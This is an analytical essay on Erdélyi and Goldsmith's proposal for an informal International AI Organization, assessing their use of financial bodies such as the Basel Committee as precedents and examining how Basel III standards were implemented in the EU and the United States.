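# Olivia J. Erdélyi's use of international financial regulation as a model for AI governance

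## Erdélyi's proposal and the financial bodies it cites

In 2018 the lawyer Olivia J. Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed a new intergovernmental body for artificial intelligence, the International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO). It would start as an informal forum where governments, companies and researchers work out non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards, and it might gain firmer powers later if enough states wanted that. The precedents they cite include a handful of bodies from international finance, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an informal committee of central banks and bank supervisors that writes non-binding international standards for banks.

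*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the original conference paper by Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), mentions finance only three times. In the introduction, they cite recent turmoil in financial markets as a warning of what happens when regulators are unprepared. Later, they list the Basel Committee among organisations that have done fairly well in international lawmaking, alongside the United Nations, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Chamber of Commerce. In the most important passage, near the end, they cite the Basel Committee, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the "G-groups" of large economies as cases where informality was the key to success, and add that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the G-groups have worked well side by side. The other examples in that passage come from trade and chemical weapons. They draw their reasoning from political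 scientists' work on why states choose binding or non-binding rules and from a socio-legal theory of transnational legal orders, rather than from finance. Transnational legal orders are sets of legal norms, with the organisations behind them, that shape how people understand and practise law across countries.

### Erdélyi's background in financial regulation

Erdélyi came to AI from financial law. She took her doctorate in law at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, with the oral examination in 2015, and published the thesis the next year as a book on European financial supervision. The "twin peaks" of its title are two supervisors, one that checks that financial firms are sound enough to survive losses and one that checks how they treat customers and behave in markets. Many countries have instead given each industry (banking, insurance, securities) its own supervisor, or put all of them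 under a single supervisor.

*Twin Peaks for Europe* (Erdélyi, 2016) starts from a problem with how insurance groups move capital. A single company with branches can move capital wherever the business needs it, but a parent with legally separate subsidiaries cannot do so freely, and such groups tend to work around the restriction with internal transactions that are hard to manage and supervise. The European Commission had proposed a remedy, the Group Support Regime, as part of Solvency II, the EU insurance rules that took effect in January 2016. Member states rejected the regime because they believed the safeguards it needed did not yet exist. Erdélyi proposes a reform to provide them. It would add an Insurance Union and a Securities Union to the EU's then-recent Banking Union, which set up common arrangements for supervising banks and dealing with failing ones. The publisher's summary calls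 the result a hybrid twin-peaks model.

All of this concerns binding EU legislation and supervisors with legal powers, whereas the Basel Committee's standards are voluntary. In the book, Erdélyi also cites work by Masciandaro and colleagues, who found that changes to supervisory structure and governance were associated with lower economic resilience in the financial crisis, and she concludes that other factors matter at least as much as good institutional design. She returns to the question of how to arrange regulators in her writing on AI, but neither the 2018 conference paper nor its 2020 revision cites the book or presents the AI proposal as an outgrowth of it.

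Besides her thesis, Erdélyi has practical experience of financial regulation. According to The New Institute's biographical page, *Olivia J. Erdélyi*, she dealt with corporate law and with European and international financial regulation in jobs at the European Commission, the EU's Court of Justice and several international law firms. She was at the University of Siegen in Germany when the first AI paper appeared, and moved to the University of Canterbury in New Zealand the same year. Her later roles are mostly in AI policy. According to the OECD's profile, *Olivia Erdelyi*, she has been a member of two expert groups on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that issued the first intergovernmental AI principles in 2019. She has also been a member of a working group at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which France and Canada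 initiated. She and Goldsmith had named both bodies in 2020 as possible homes for their proposal. She has also worked on technical standards at the International Organization for Standardization and, according to IPIE's *Olivia Erdelyi*, as a lead auditor at the company SGS.

### Hard and soft law, formal and informal bodies

Lawyers disagree about what makes international law "hard" or "soft". Some look only at whether a rule binds, others at whether it changes behaviour. Erdélyi and Goldsmith adopt a definition by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, because it covers institutions as well as rules. It has three dimensions:

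- precision, or how exactly a rule specifies what to do;
- obligation, or how far the rule legally binds those it addresses;
- delegation, or whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply the rule.

Hard law is binding, is precise or can be made so by a court or further regulation, and empowers a third party to interpret and enforce it. Soft law falls short on at least one of these dimensions. A binding treaty full of vague promises is therefore soft law. So are the Basel Committee's standards for bank capital, which are numerically exact but not legally binding.

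Erdélyi and her co-author similarly distinguish formal from informal intergovernmental organisations, relying on Felicity Vabulas and Snidal. A formal one, such as the United Nations or the WTO, has a binding founding act (a treaty, or a legal act of another such organisation), a defined membership and substantial permanent institutions. An informal one is based on an openly shared expectation that its members have not put into legal form. Its members recognise one another without a legal act, and it has no significant permanent institutions. Non-governmental organisations, whose members are not states, form a separate class governed by national law.

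These definitions are not fully consistent. Erdélyi and Goldsmith describe intergovernmental organisations as formal entities that rest on an agreement under international law and have at least one organ whose will is distinct from that of the members. An informal organisation, as they then describe it, would not meet the first requirement. The inconsistency barely weakens the argument, but it leaves unclear how much legal substance the IAIO would have when first established.

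A larger simplification is that they treat the bindingness of law and the formality of institutions as a single scale. Their table of trade-offs puts hard law and high institutional formality in one column, and soft law and low formality in the other. But formal organisations often issue non-binding standards, such as the OECD's AI principles. So even if AI needs soft law at first, because states do not yet agree and the technology keeps changing, the body issuing it need not be informal.

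### What the financial bodies do

The Basel Committee is the clearest example of an informal body with wide influence. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) industrial countries set it up at the end of 1974, after serious disturbances in currency and banking markets, notably the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany. Its best-known early product, the Capital Accord of 1988, called on banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The Committee expanded in 2009 and 2014, and now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions. The members are central banks and supervisory authorities, so the term "intergovernmental" fits it a little loosely.

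Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus. Members commit to adopting its standards through national rule-making by a deadline the Committee sets, and they may go further than the standards require. The Committee has no founding treaty or legal personality, yet countries outside it have also widely adopted its standards, according to the book chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance*.

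The BIS, also in Basel, is a bank for central banks. It helps them manage their reserves of gold and foreign currency, carries out economic research and gives them a place to meet. None of these functions gives it power to make rules for states. BIS's *Overview* reports that it has 63 member central banks and monetary authorities and about 600 staff. *Bank for International Settlements (BIS)*, a page by Sweden's Riksbank, describes it as a limited liability company owned by the central banks.

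The Bank for International Settlements is an odd example of informality, because Germany, France, Britain and other governments founded it by an agreement in 1930, at first to handle German reparations after the First World War, according to iiab.live's *Bank for International Settlements*. Erdélyi and Goldsmith are referring to how the bank worked, especially in its first years and during the Second World War, and they rely on a history of central bank cooperation by Claudio Borio and Gianni Toniolo.

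The G-groups are regular meetings of governments, and sometimes of their finance ministers and central bank governors. The G7 consists of seven large advanced economies, and the G20 adds major emerging ones such as China, India and Brazil. The groups have no treaty and cannot bind even their members, but their support carries political weight. In 1996, G7 finance ministers called for effective supervision in all important financial centres, which prompted the Basel Committee to write its core principles for bank supervisors. In 2010, after the financial crisis, G20 leaders endorsed the Committee's new capital and liquidity standards.

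The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities and the bodies that write standards for each part of the financial system. Erdélyi and Goldsmith do not mention it in their 2018 or 2020 texts, although it would have served their purpose. The FSB grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which received its mandate from the G7 in 1999. In 2009 the G20 called for a successor with "a stronger institutional basis", according to the FSB charter. The FSB's members include the G20 countries, Hong Kong, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland, as well as bodies such as the European Central Bank. It is a non-profit association under Swiss law, not a treaty organisation, and its policies are not legally binding. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, it takes decisions by consensus and reports to the G20.

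Of all these bodies, only the IMF can place states under obligations. It is a formal intergovernmental organisation founded by treaty, and nearly every country is a member. It monitors its members' economies and lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Members have duties under the treaty, and governments that borrow must meet the Fund's conditions to keep receiving the money. The broker Titan FX, in *FSB (Financial Stability Board)*, contrasts the IMF's binding rescue loans with the FSB's reliance on peer pressure.

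The informal bodies in this group have support from other institutions and from governments. The BIS houses both the Basel Committee and the FSB and provides the Committee's secretariat, and G20 governments lend their authority to what the two bodies agree. An AI body modelled on the Basel Committee would need some equivalent of the BIS. The 2018 paper does not identify one, though the 2020 revision begins to.

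### How the proposal changed between 2018 and 2022

Erdélyi and Goldsmith later recalled that when they wrote the conference paper, there was virtually no discussion of how to organise international AI governance, least of all among governments. A new organisation seemed the natural suggestion. They wanted the IAIO in place before states settled on diverging policies that would be politically difficult to reverse. They left most details of its design to later research.

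In August of the same year, Erdélyi (2018) restated the joint proposal in *Regulation*, a paper she wrote alone for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, and discussed where the IAIO should be based. She wanted a country that others regard as neutral. She considered Switzerland the obvious choice, but thought New Zealand and Australia were also very good candidates because they are relatively small and on friendly terms with other countries. She suggested that their governments might convene an informal conference to discuss the idea. As a possible stopgap, if industry self-regulation worked at home, the two countries could propose a similar international role for the Partnership on AI, an industry consortium, until governments had organised themselves. She named no financial body in this paper.

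Erdélyi wrote *The case for a global AI framework* for the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe. The essay is undated, but its series introduction places it in 2019. By then she was open to "a new or an existing intergovernmental organization". She also took a harder line on sovereignty. The joint paper treats the control over its own decisions that a state gives up by joining an arrangement as a political fact that the IAIO has to work around. In the essay, she asks whether states should still be able to invoke sovereignty at all to justify unilateral decisions with effects across borders.

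The revision of May 2020, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, carries the change of mind into the joint proposal. Several organisations had taken up AI in the meantime, and the authors now thought it counterproductive to add another if one of these could do the job. They judged four to be viable:

- the OECD's AI Policy Observatory;
- the AI work of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture;
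- the Global Governance on AI Roundtable, which met in Dubai;
- the GPAI, whose structure was still unclear.

With the OECD, they saw an advantage in having an informal forum backed by an established formal organisation. The Basel Committee has roughly this relation to the BIS, although they do not draw that comparison. They ruled out the World Economic Forum because it is not intergovernmental. They set aside the G7 and G20 because these groups deal with much more than AI and are more useful as they are, flexible and quick to mobilise. This is a curious result for the financial precedent, since the same paper still presents the G-groups as an example of informality succeeding.

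The revision keeps the conference paper's two passages on financial institutions almost word for word, but drops the warning about financial turmoil. The authors originally listed the BIS, the Basel Committee and the G-groups as successes of informality, but now write that this "seems to be the case". The revision keeps the idea of a neutral host country but does not mention New Zealand or Australia. Much of the new material concerns communication. The authors argue that businesses tend to see regulation as something the state imposes on them, and would do better to treat it as a process in which they take part.

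*Government Information Quarterly* published the proposal in October 2022 as Erdélyi and Goldsmith's *Regulating artificial intelligence*. In their 2020 abstract, they had proposed a framework "organized around a new AI regulatory agency", but the 2022 abstract refers only to an international governance framework that would lead efforts towards consistent regulation. The later abstract also adds "agency problems" to the obstacles, an economists' term for the problems that arise when people who act on behalf of others have their own interests, and includes a simplified impact assessment of different options for regulatory architecture and governance design. Erdélyi's 2016 book took much the same approach, setting out objectives for European financial supervision and then comparing the policy options for reaching them.

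## Why the proposal starts with non-binding standards

Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue that states should coordinate their AI rules early and start with soft law and an informal body.

### Why states should coordinate early

The argument begins with the effects of a country's AI rules on developers and users elsewhere. Erdélyi wrote in her Australian paper that domestic policymakers can hardly control these effects and often do not want to. If countries regulate separately, their rules tend to conflict. People who have to follow more than one set find this difficult, come to see national law as the wrong tool, and press for international rules. Erdélyi and Goldsmith would rather have states coordinate from the start than wait for that pressure to build.

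They want to act quickly because governments find it hard to reverse policies they have already adopted, and because unregulated AI applications may do harm in the meantime. Erdélyi adds a reason for coordinating from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz: AI is more likely to raise welfare broadly and less likely to worsen inequality if regulation reaches as far as AI's effects do.

In their 2018 paper, Erdélyi and Goldsmith warned about turbulence in financial markets and wrote that the stakes were higher still with AI: "We must get it right the first time." This is a reason to act early, but not to choose soft law. It is also in tension with the rest of the paper, because one of the main attractions of soft law is that states can get things wrong at first and then revise them. They do not specify which turbulence they mean. If they mean the global financial crisis, the Basel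 Committee had been issuing standards for decades when that crisis began, so the unprepared regulators include a body that the paper counts as a success.

Cross-border effects also do not prove that states need a common framework, because countries could recognise one another's rules instead. And while nobody knows which AI rules work, letting countries try different ones has some value. Erdélyi and Goldsmith partly allowed for this in 2020, when they accepted that national regimes would differ and asked only for enough coordination to prevent clashes.

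Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue that getting governments to agree is not enough to make international rules work. They draw on the sociologist Terence Halliday and the legal scholar Gregory Shaffer to describe what can go wrong. States may disagree about what the problem is. Influential domestic groups that lost the international negotiations, or took no part in them, may block the rules at home. Negotiators may cover up disagreements with vague wording, which each country then applies in its own way. A rule is most likely to succeed where it fits a country's existing institutions and culture. Erdélyi and Goldsmith add that rules change behaviour when people accept and understand them, and that binding rules are not necessarily better accepted or understood. If so, states give up less by starting with non-binding standards than one might expect.

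### What soft law offers and what it costs

For the advantages of soft law, they rely mainly on Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, and on the legal scholars Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer. They list these benefits:

- States can agree quickly, because a non-binding text takes less bargaining and drafting and needs no ratification.
- Sovereignty costs are low, since states keep more control over how they cooperate.
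- States can easily revise what they have agreed when circumstances change.
- Governments have time to gather expertise, test solutions and learn from one another before they commit themselves.
- Companies, universities and other non-state actors can take part directly. Soft law is the only kind they can use to order their own dealings.

Some of these benefits may be smaller than they look. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, doubt that ratification is usually much of an obstacle to treaties. Authoritarian governments rarely face a legislature that can stop them, parliamentary governments usually control theirs, and even a US president can conclude binding agreements without the Senate. They also point out that when an agreement is flexible enough for a state to leave easily, that state has to worry that its partners can leave too.

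Erdélyi and Goldsmith also claim that soft law evens out differences in power. They say it lets strong states secure their interests while giving up less sovereignty, and partly protects weak states from pressure. The evidence for this is mixed. The political scientist Randall Stone has argued that the formal rules of international organisations benefit weak states, while informal practices within them benefit powerful ones. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, find this too simple, since weak states also use informal groups to their advantage, but they agree that formal organisations give weak states some security against arbitrary treatment.

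Erdélyi and Goldsmith concede that soft law's main drawback is a weaker compliance pull, meaning that it puts less pressure on states to follow the rules. In 2020 they called this its "central weakness". They maintain in both versions of the paper that the benefits "plentifully compensate" for it, but supply no evidence in either.

Guzman and Meyer argue that states comply with agreements because a state that breaks one may lose its reputation as a reliable partner, suffer retaliation, or find that the other parties stop complying too. A state loses more by breaking a treaty than by breaking a non-binding promise, so treaties deter more violations. But much of that loss benefits no one. When a company pays damages for breaking a contract, the other side gains what the company loses, whereas nobody gains when a state loses its reputation, and retaliation usually hurts both sides. States may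 therefore prefer soft law even though they expect more violations under it.

Suppose that each violation destroys 10 units of cooperation between the parties, and that the penalties destroy a further 2 units under soft law and 12 under a treaty. If the chance of a violation is 30% under soft law and 20% under the treaty, the expected loss is 3.6 units under soft law (0.3 × 12) and 4.4 under the treaty (0.2 × 22), so soft law is better. If the treaty cut the chance to 10%, its expected loss would be 2.2 units, and the treaty would be better. The treaty also becomes more attractive as the damage from each violation grows. This weakens the case for starting with soft law on the uses of AI that Erdélyi and Goldsmith think pose an existential threat.

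Guzman and Meyer make other arguments that support the proposal better. Soft law can sometimes change behaviour more than a treaty would, because states may promise more when the promise does not bind them. Soft law also makes it easier for a state to abandon an outdated rule and bring others along, although it makes cheating easier too.

### The six trade-offs

Erdélyi and Goldsmith consider six trade-offs to decide how formal the IAIO should be. They compile these from Abbott and Snidal, Guzman and Meyer, and Vabulas and Snidal.

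| Hard law and formal bodies | Soft law and informal bodies | What they conclude about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | Flexible cooperation | Start with flexibility. AI is too new, and states disagree too much, for binding rules. |
| Delegation, with high sovereignty costs | State autonomy, with low sovereignty costs | A body with binding powers would suit AI better, but states will not yet agree to one. |
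| Collective control of information | Close control of information | States guard important technologies, so start with close control. They will have to share more if they later adopt treaties that need checking. |
| Low transaction costs in the long term | Low costs of reaching a first agreement | Start cheaply, because the need for rules is urgent. Standard procedures can come later. |
| Complex central administration | Minimal administration | Keep the body small until its purpose, membership and agenda are clear. |
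| Management of routine problems | Management of crises and uncertainty | AI is extraordinarily uncertain, so states need time and flexibility to find common ground. |

The conclusions on cost, administration and uncertainty follow fairly easily from the criteria. The conclusion on information is weaker, because Erdélyi and Goldsmith say that close control of information typically works within a fairly homogeneous group, yet they expect the IAIO's members to be very heterogeneous.

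Two of their criteria favour binding commitments, or hard law. They think states will probably want to cooperate sincerely, since none can escape the changes AI brings, and hard law lets a state signal that it is sincere. They also expect violations to be hard to detect, because checking takes technical expertise that weaker countries in particular may lack. But they decide that the novelty of AI and the depth of disagreement about it, which favour non-binding standards, matter more for now.

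The argument for soft law is weakest on sovereignty. By Erdélyi and Goldsmith's general criteria, states can safely keep their autonomy when an agreement largely enforces itself, because the gains from cooperating exceed the temptation to cheat, or when one country's choices hardly affect others. AI, as they describe it, meets neither condition. They expect strong incentives to cheat, because AI will shift the balance of power between countries, and they expect national policies to have large effects abroad. The cross-border effects that justify the IAIO are therefore also a reason not to make it informal. Erdélyi and Goldsmith acknowledge this, writing that a highly institutionalised body with binding powers to legislate, settle disputes and enforce "would be better suited", and that strong collective oversight and enforcement will "probably be indispensable" in the long run.

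Their sources support that concession. Guzman and Meyer's simplest case for soft law applies where no state has a reason to deviate once a rule is settled, as with a 1982 memorandum that harmonises how countries inspect ships in port. Guzman and Meyer think hard law may be preferable where states fear that one of them may later have a reason to defect. Vabulas and Snidal find that informal bodies are good at sharing information and coordinating, but cannot effectively monitor or punish violations.

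A treaty alone would not make violations easier to detect either. Guzman and Meyer note that the threat of a bad reputation deters states too little when outsiders cannot see what they have done. States would need to let inspectors or some other third party check on them, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect states to resist this kind of delegation most because AI has military uses.

### Whether soft law is the best option or the available one

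Some reasons for using soft law would hold even if every government were ready to sign a treaty. Nobody can write good binding rules for problems that are not yet understood, and a body without a settled purpose has little use for a large staff. Abbott and Snidal argue more generally that different forms of law offer "superior institutional solutions" in different circumstances, so soft law need not be a fallback.

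Erdélyi's ideas about domestic regulation suggest that she takes uncertainty about AI seriously as a reason to start with non-binding standards. In her Australian paper, she proposes that an existing AI forum in New Zealand become a self-regulatory association. It would begin as a place to exchange information and could later take on rule-making, monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution. She recommends the same gradual sequence here because AI is so uncertain, even though no state gives up sovereignty.

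For delegation, however, the case rests on what states will accept. Erdélyi and Goldsmith think a stronger body would work better, but they settle for a weaker one because international consensus on anything more is "off the table". They propose using the informal period to build expertise and common ground, so that states might eventually agree to a formal organisation with regulatory powers and perhaps the power to resolve conflicts.

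However, Erdélyi calls this prospect "probably rather remote", a view also found in the 2020 paper. The authors think enforcement is probably indispensable, but it depends on a change they do not expect soon. They hope states will learn from cooperating and want more of it, but they set no date or condition for moving to firmer rules and do not discuss what should happen if serious harm occurs before states reach consensus.

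Vabulas and Snidal stress that informal bodies do not naturally develop into formal ones. Their 2011 list contains about 30 informal bodies, past and present, and records only two, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the Gas Exporting Countries Forum, as having become formal or given way to a formal successor. Several others ended or gave way to another informal group. This suggests that formalisation is the exception, but the proportion is only a rough guide because the list was preliminary and some of the bodies were young.

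Starting informally might make a formal body less likely. Vabulas and Snidal observe that some states use informal bodies to block formal ones that would produce results they dislike. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that hard and soft law often work against each other. Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite this work when discussing rivalry between overlapping legal orders, but they don't apply it to their own plan to move from soft law to hard law. A state that benefited from voluntary AI standards could argue that they made a treaty unnecessary.

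There is also a middle ground between a discussion forum and a treaty organisation. Abbott and Biersteker (2024), in *Soft Pooling*, show how states take collective decisions through informal bodies without creating legal obligations or delegating authority. The IAIO could become more useful by taking decisions this way while remaining informal, though it would still have no power to inspect or enforce.

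### What the precedents can support

Erdélyi and Goldsmith settle on an informal body because of the trade-offs, and only then turn to precedents. Their reasoning would be the same without the precedents, which they cite to reassure the reader that other fields have managed with various degrees of formality.

The Basel Committee is the best of the financial examples. Vabulas and Snidal class it as informal, though they note that it has a permanent secretariat and has become more formal over time. They also explain how informality might help. The Committee encourages countries to converge on common standards without trying to harmonise every detail of bank supervision, so countries give up little sovereignty. Erdélyi and Goldsmith offer no such explanation and do not define success. For the Committee, success seems to mean influence on international lawmaking, which is not the same as making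 banks safer. The BIS is a weaker example because it has a formal founding agreement.

Erdélyi uses the IMF and the G-groups differently, as an example of formal and informal bodies working together. Vabulas and Snidal describe how members of a small group such as the G8 (the G7 with Russia) settle their position among themselves and then take it to the IMF. For the members, the group complements the IMF, but states outside it may see it as a place where the great powers decide matters in advance and present everyone else with the result. The arrangement also depends on the IMF having the money and legal authority to act on what the group agrees, and no comparable organisation exists for AI.

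The two examples from outside finance have similar limits. The GATT, the trade agreement of 1947, gave way to the WTO in 1995, and it is the only precedent in the papers for formalising later. Vabulas and Snidal explain the change in a way that suits Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal, saying that members learned the benefits of cooperation and came to want stronger enforcement. But the GATT contained binding trade commitments from the beginning and lacked a proper organisation, so it shows an institution becoming more formal, not soft law turning into hard law. Finance offers no example of either change on the scale the IAIO would need. The Basel Committee's standards are still voluntary after half a century, and the FSB has a firmer structure than its predecessor but no binding powers.

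The other non-financial example is the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls to limit the spread of chemical and biological weapons. It too has a formal partner, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a treaty body that is responsible for inspecting members for violations. Since Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect AI violations to be hard to detect, this precedent arguably supports a treaty with inspectors more than an informal forum.

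These cases don't show that informality causes success. Showing that would require comparing informal bodies, including ones that failed, with formal bodies that faced similar problems. Erdélyi and Goldsmith list only successes, and they count formal organisations such as the United Nations and the WTO among them. The 2020 paper's conclusion that "many different settings can be successful" is close to an admission of this. The growth in informal bodies shows that states are willing to set them up, but not how well they work. According to Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, their number has risen from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while formal organisations have only increased from 320 to 340.

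States may also choose informal bodies for reasons that have little to do with performance. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that they prefer informal bodies when domestic constraints make a formal one undesirable or unachievable, or when their negotiators are fairly independent and want to stay that way. Where states disagree, the more powerful ones may get the form they want. Central bankers are a good example of independent negotiators. Their independence could explain both why the Basel Committee is informal and why its members found it easy to agree. If so, an AI body could copy the Committee's informality without getting the same results.

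## How non-binding standards take effect, and where they fail

The case for soft law depends on non-binding rules changing what governments and companies do. Erdélyi and Goldsmith take their explanation of how this happens from Halliday and Shaffer's work on transnational legal orders, but they do not apply it to finance. The explanation is easier to check there than in AI because states have renegotiated bank capital standards several times since 1988, and the Basel Committee publishes grades for how closely its members' rules follow those standards.

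### The cycle of international and national lawmaking

In this account, governments write an agreed international rule into national law, and the effects can extend beyond the law itself. Tasks may move between the state and the private sector, new agencies may appear, and regulators, ministries and courts may gain or lose power relative to one another. Different kinds of expert come into demand, and people begin to expect different things of the state. Those who dislike the results push back, negotiators reopen the rule, and the cycle repeats until the norm settles. A norm settles when people accept it as legitimate and routinely act on it, so enacting the rule is not enough if nobody follows it.

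Erdélyi and Goldsmith name three points where non-binding standards can fail. Actors may disagree about what the problem is (diagnostic struggles), domestic groups that were absent from the negotiations or lost there may block the result (actor mismatch), and compromise texts may be ambiguous.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith think countries accept a rule more readily if it is clear and, above all, fits their institutions. It also helps if respected actors made the rule in a fair process and if it solves the problem it was meant for. A rule also needs intermediaries, such as officials, industry specialists or academics, who know both the international and the national side and can carry ideas between them. Powerful states can force a rule on weaker ones, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith think coercion destroys its legitimacy, so any change is symbolic and does not last.

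This account is hard to refute because the cycle has no set length, so both quick acceptance and decades of dispute are consistent with it. Basel's record can still show which of these mechanisms matter in practice and whether the list leaves anything out.

### One capital rule, from Basel to a bank

For example, a bank might have €100 million of corporate loans and €100 million of residential mortgages. The 1988 accord weights the corporate loans at 100% and the mortgages, which it treats as safer, at 50%. The bank's risk-weighted assets are therefore €150 million (100 × 1 + 100 × 0.5), and it must hold at least 8% of that, or €12 million, as capital. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

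The rule is exact, but it does not bind the bank until a national authority turns it into law. Basel III, the standards the Committee agreed after the financial crisis, kept the 8% minimum, tightened the definition of capital and added requirements. The Committee issued it in 2010, and US regulators adopted rules based on it in 2013, according to *Bank Capital Reforms* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In the EU, a regulation and a directive made the standards law from 1 January 2014, according to A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee Assesses the EU Implementation of the Basel Capital Framework*.

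From then on, a European bank with too little capital was breaking EU law. Since November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks, and it can require a bank to hold more than the legal minimum. So although the standard is soft law between states, banks are legally bound by it. Much of its success comes from this legal enforcement, which depends on national and EU authorities with powers to inspect and punish.

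Legislators can also change a standard's numbers when they write it into law. Suppose a country lowers the weight on the corporate loans from 100% to 75% to encourage lending. Risk-weighted assets fall to €125 million and the required capital to €10 million. A bank with €12 million of capital then reports a capital ratio of 9.6% instead of 8%, although it is no safer. *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes this effect in the EU's 2013 rules. The rules gave lower weights to loans to small and medium-sized firms and more room for zero weights on government debt, so banks reported higher ratios than full compliance would have produced, and investors could not tell how much higher.

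### How closely countries follow the standards

Adoption has been wide. According to the BIS's history of the Committee, virtually all countries with internationally active banks introduced the 1988 accord.

Countries have been slower with the last part of Basel III, which the Committee agreed between 2017 and 2019 and wanted in force by January 2023. According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025), the new credit risk rules were in effect in about 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. So was the "output floor", which limits how far banks can reduce their requirements by using their own risk models. The new rules on market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets, were in effect in nearly 40%. More than 40% of the jurisdictions had put the final standards into effect only in the previous twelve months. In March 2026, the Committee's oversight body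 reported that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding reforms or would do so shortly (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026).

These percentages are shares of jurisdictions, not of banks or assets, so the United States counts no more than Argentina. They also include rules that depart from the standards. The Committee checks for such departures in a separate peer review, the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. Officials from other jurisdictions compare a member's rules with the Basel text, a second team checks their work, and the member publishes a response. By the end of 2016, the Committee had reviewed all its members' rules on risk-based capital.

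In December 2014, the Committee published its reviews of the EU and the United States on the same day. It gave each part of their rules one of four grades:

| Grade | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

In the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014), the EU received its worst grade for exempting certain derivatives from a capital charge that covers losses when the other party's credit deteriorates. The two jurisdictions with the most influence over the standards followed them less closely than Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada, which had all received the top overall grade by then.

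Members usually correct at least some of the flaws reviewers find. The Risk.net article *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* counted 98 flaws in national rules across the reviews it covered, 32 of them material, and reported that authorities had addressed most of them. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reported that the UK received the second-highest grade in more recent reviews of its rules on stable funding and on large exposures to a single borrower. The Basel Committee began another round of reviews in 2025, covering the leverage ratio and the final capital reforms. It plans to publish reports on the EU and the United States in 2027 and 2029.

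Bruegel points out a serious limitation of the grades, which is that reviewers look at what the rules require, not at how well supervisors enforce them. A country could receive the top grade without enforcing its rules on banks. The political scientist Andrew Walter studied this gap in *Governing Finance* (2008), a book on Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. He found that "mock compliance" was common, with governments adopting international standards on paper while banks, companies and supervisors departed from them in practice. It was most likely where real compliance would have been expensive for the private sector and outsiders could not easily check. These governments had adopted the standards under heavy pressure from the IMF and from markets, so the finding supports Erdélyi and Goldsmith's view that coercion produces symbolic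 change.

Figures on actual capital are more encouraging for large international banks. According to the Basel Committee, their highest-quality capital averaged 13.9% of risk-weighted assets in the first half of 2025, and the banks in the sample were together only €1.0 billion short of the final Basel III requirements. These figures do not prove that the standards caused the improvement, since banks, investors and national regulators all had their own reasons to want more capital after 2008. The ratios also depend on risk weights, which banks partly calculate themselves.

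### The European and American disputes

The EU's departures from Basel III are a fairly clear case of actor mismatch, because the European Parliament had to approve the EU's rules but had no seat in the Basel negotiations. Bruegel reports that after the Basel Committee gave the EU a bad grade in 2014, leaders of the Parliament's main political groups attacked the Committee as "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency". Bruegel finds this unconvincing, since G20 leaders, including those of the EU and its largest countries, had repeatedly endorsed Basel III. But the leaders' endorsement did not commit the Parliament to adopting the standards.

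Poor fit with national conditions explains several deviations at least as well. The euro area had no adequate common fiscal framework, which in Bruegel's view largely explains why the EU treated its members' government debt as riskless. The Basel standards are only for large international banks, but the EU applied the same rules to all its banks, so any concession meant for small lenders also covered large ones and breached the standards. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred bank regulations from referring to agency credit ratings, which the Basel text relied on. Both American components with poor grades received them for this reason.

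The dispute over derivatives shows that a standard can be revised after it is issued. According to Mondo Visione, the European Commission defended the exemption partly by noting that the Committee itself had decided in September 2014 to make major changes to this capital charge. It is unclear how much European resistance contributed to that decision. A revised charge became part of the final reforms and was in effect in nearly 70% of member jurisdictions by September 2025.

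The US retreat from Basel III is a harder case. In July 2023, US regulators proposed rules to complete Basel III that would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the affected bank holding companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banks lobbied hard and ran a publicity campaign aimed far beyond their industry. In September 2024, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced that the regulators would weaken or remove key parts, according to GlobalMarkets' *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel*. The estimated increase for the largest banks fell to 9%, but regulators never finalized this version either.

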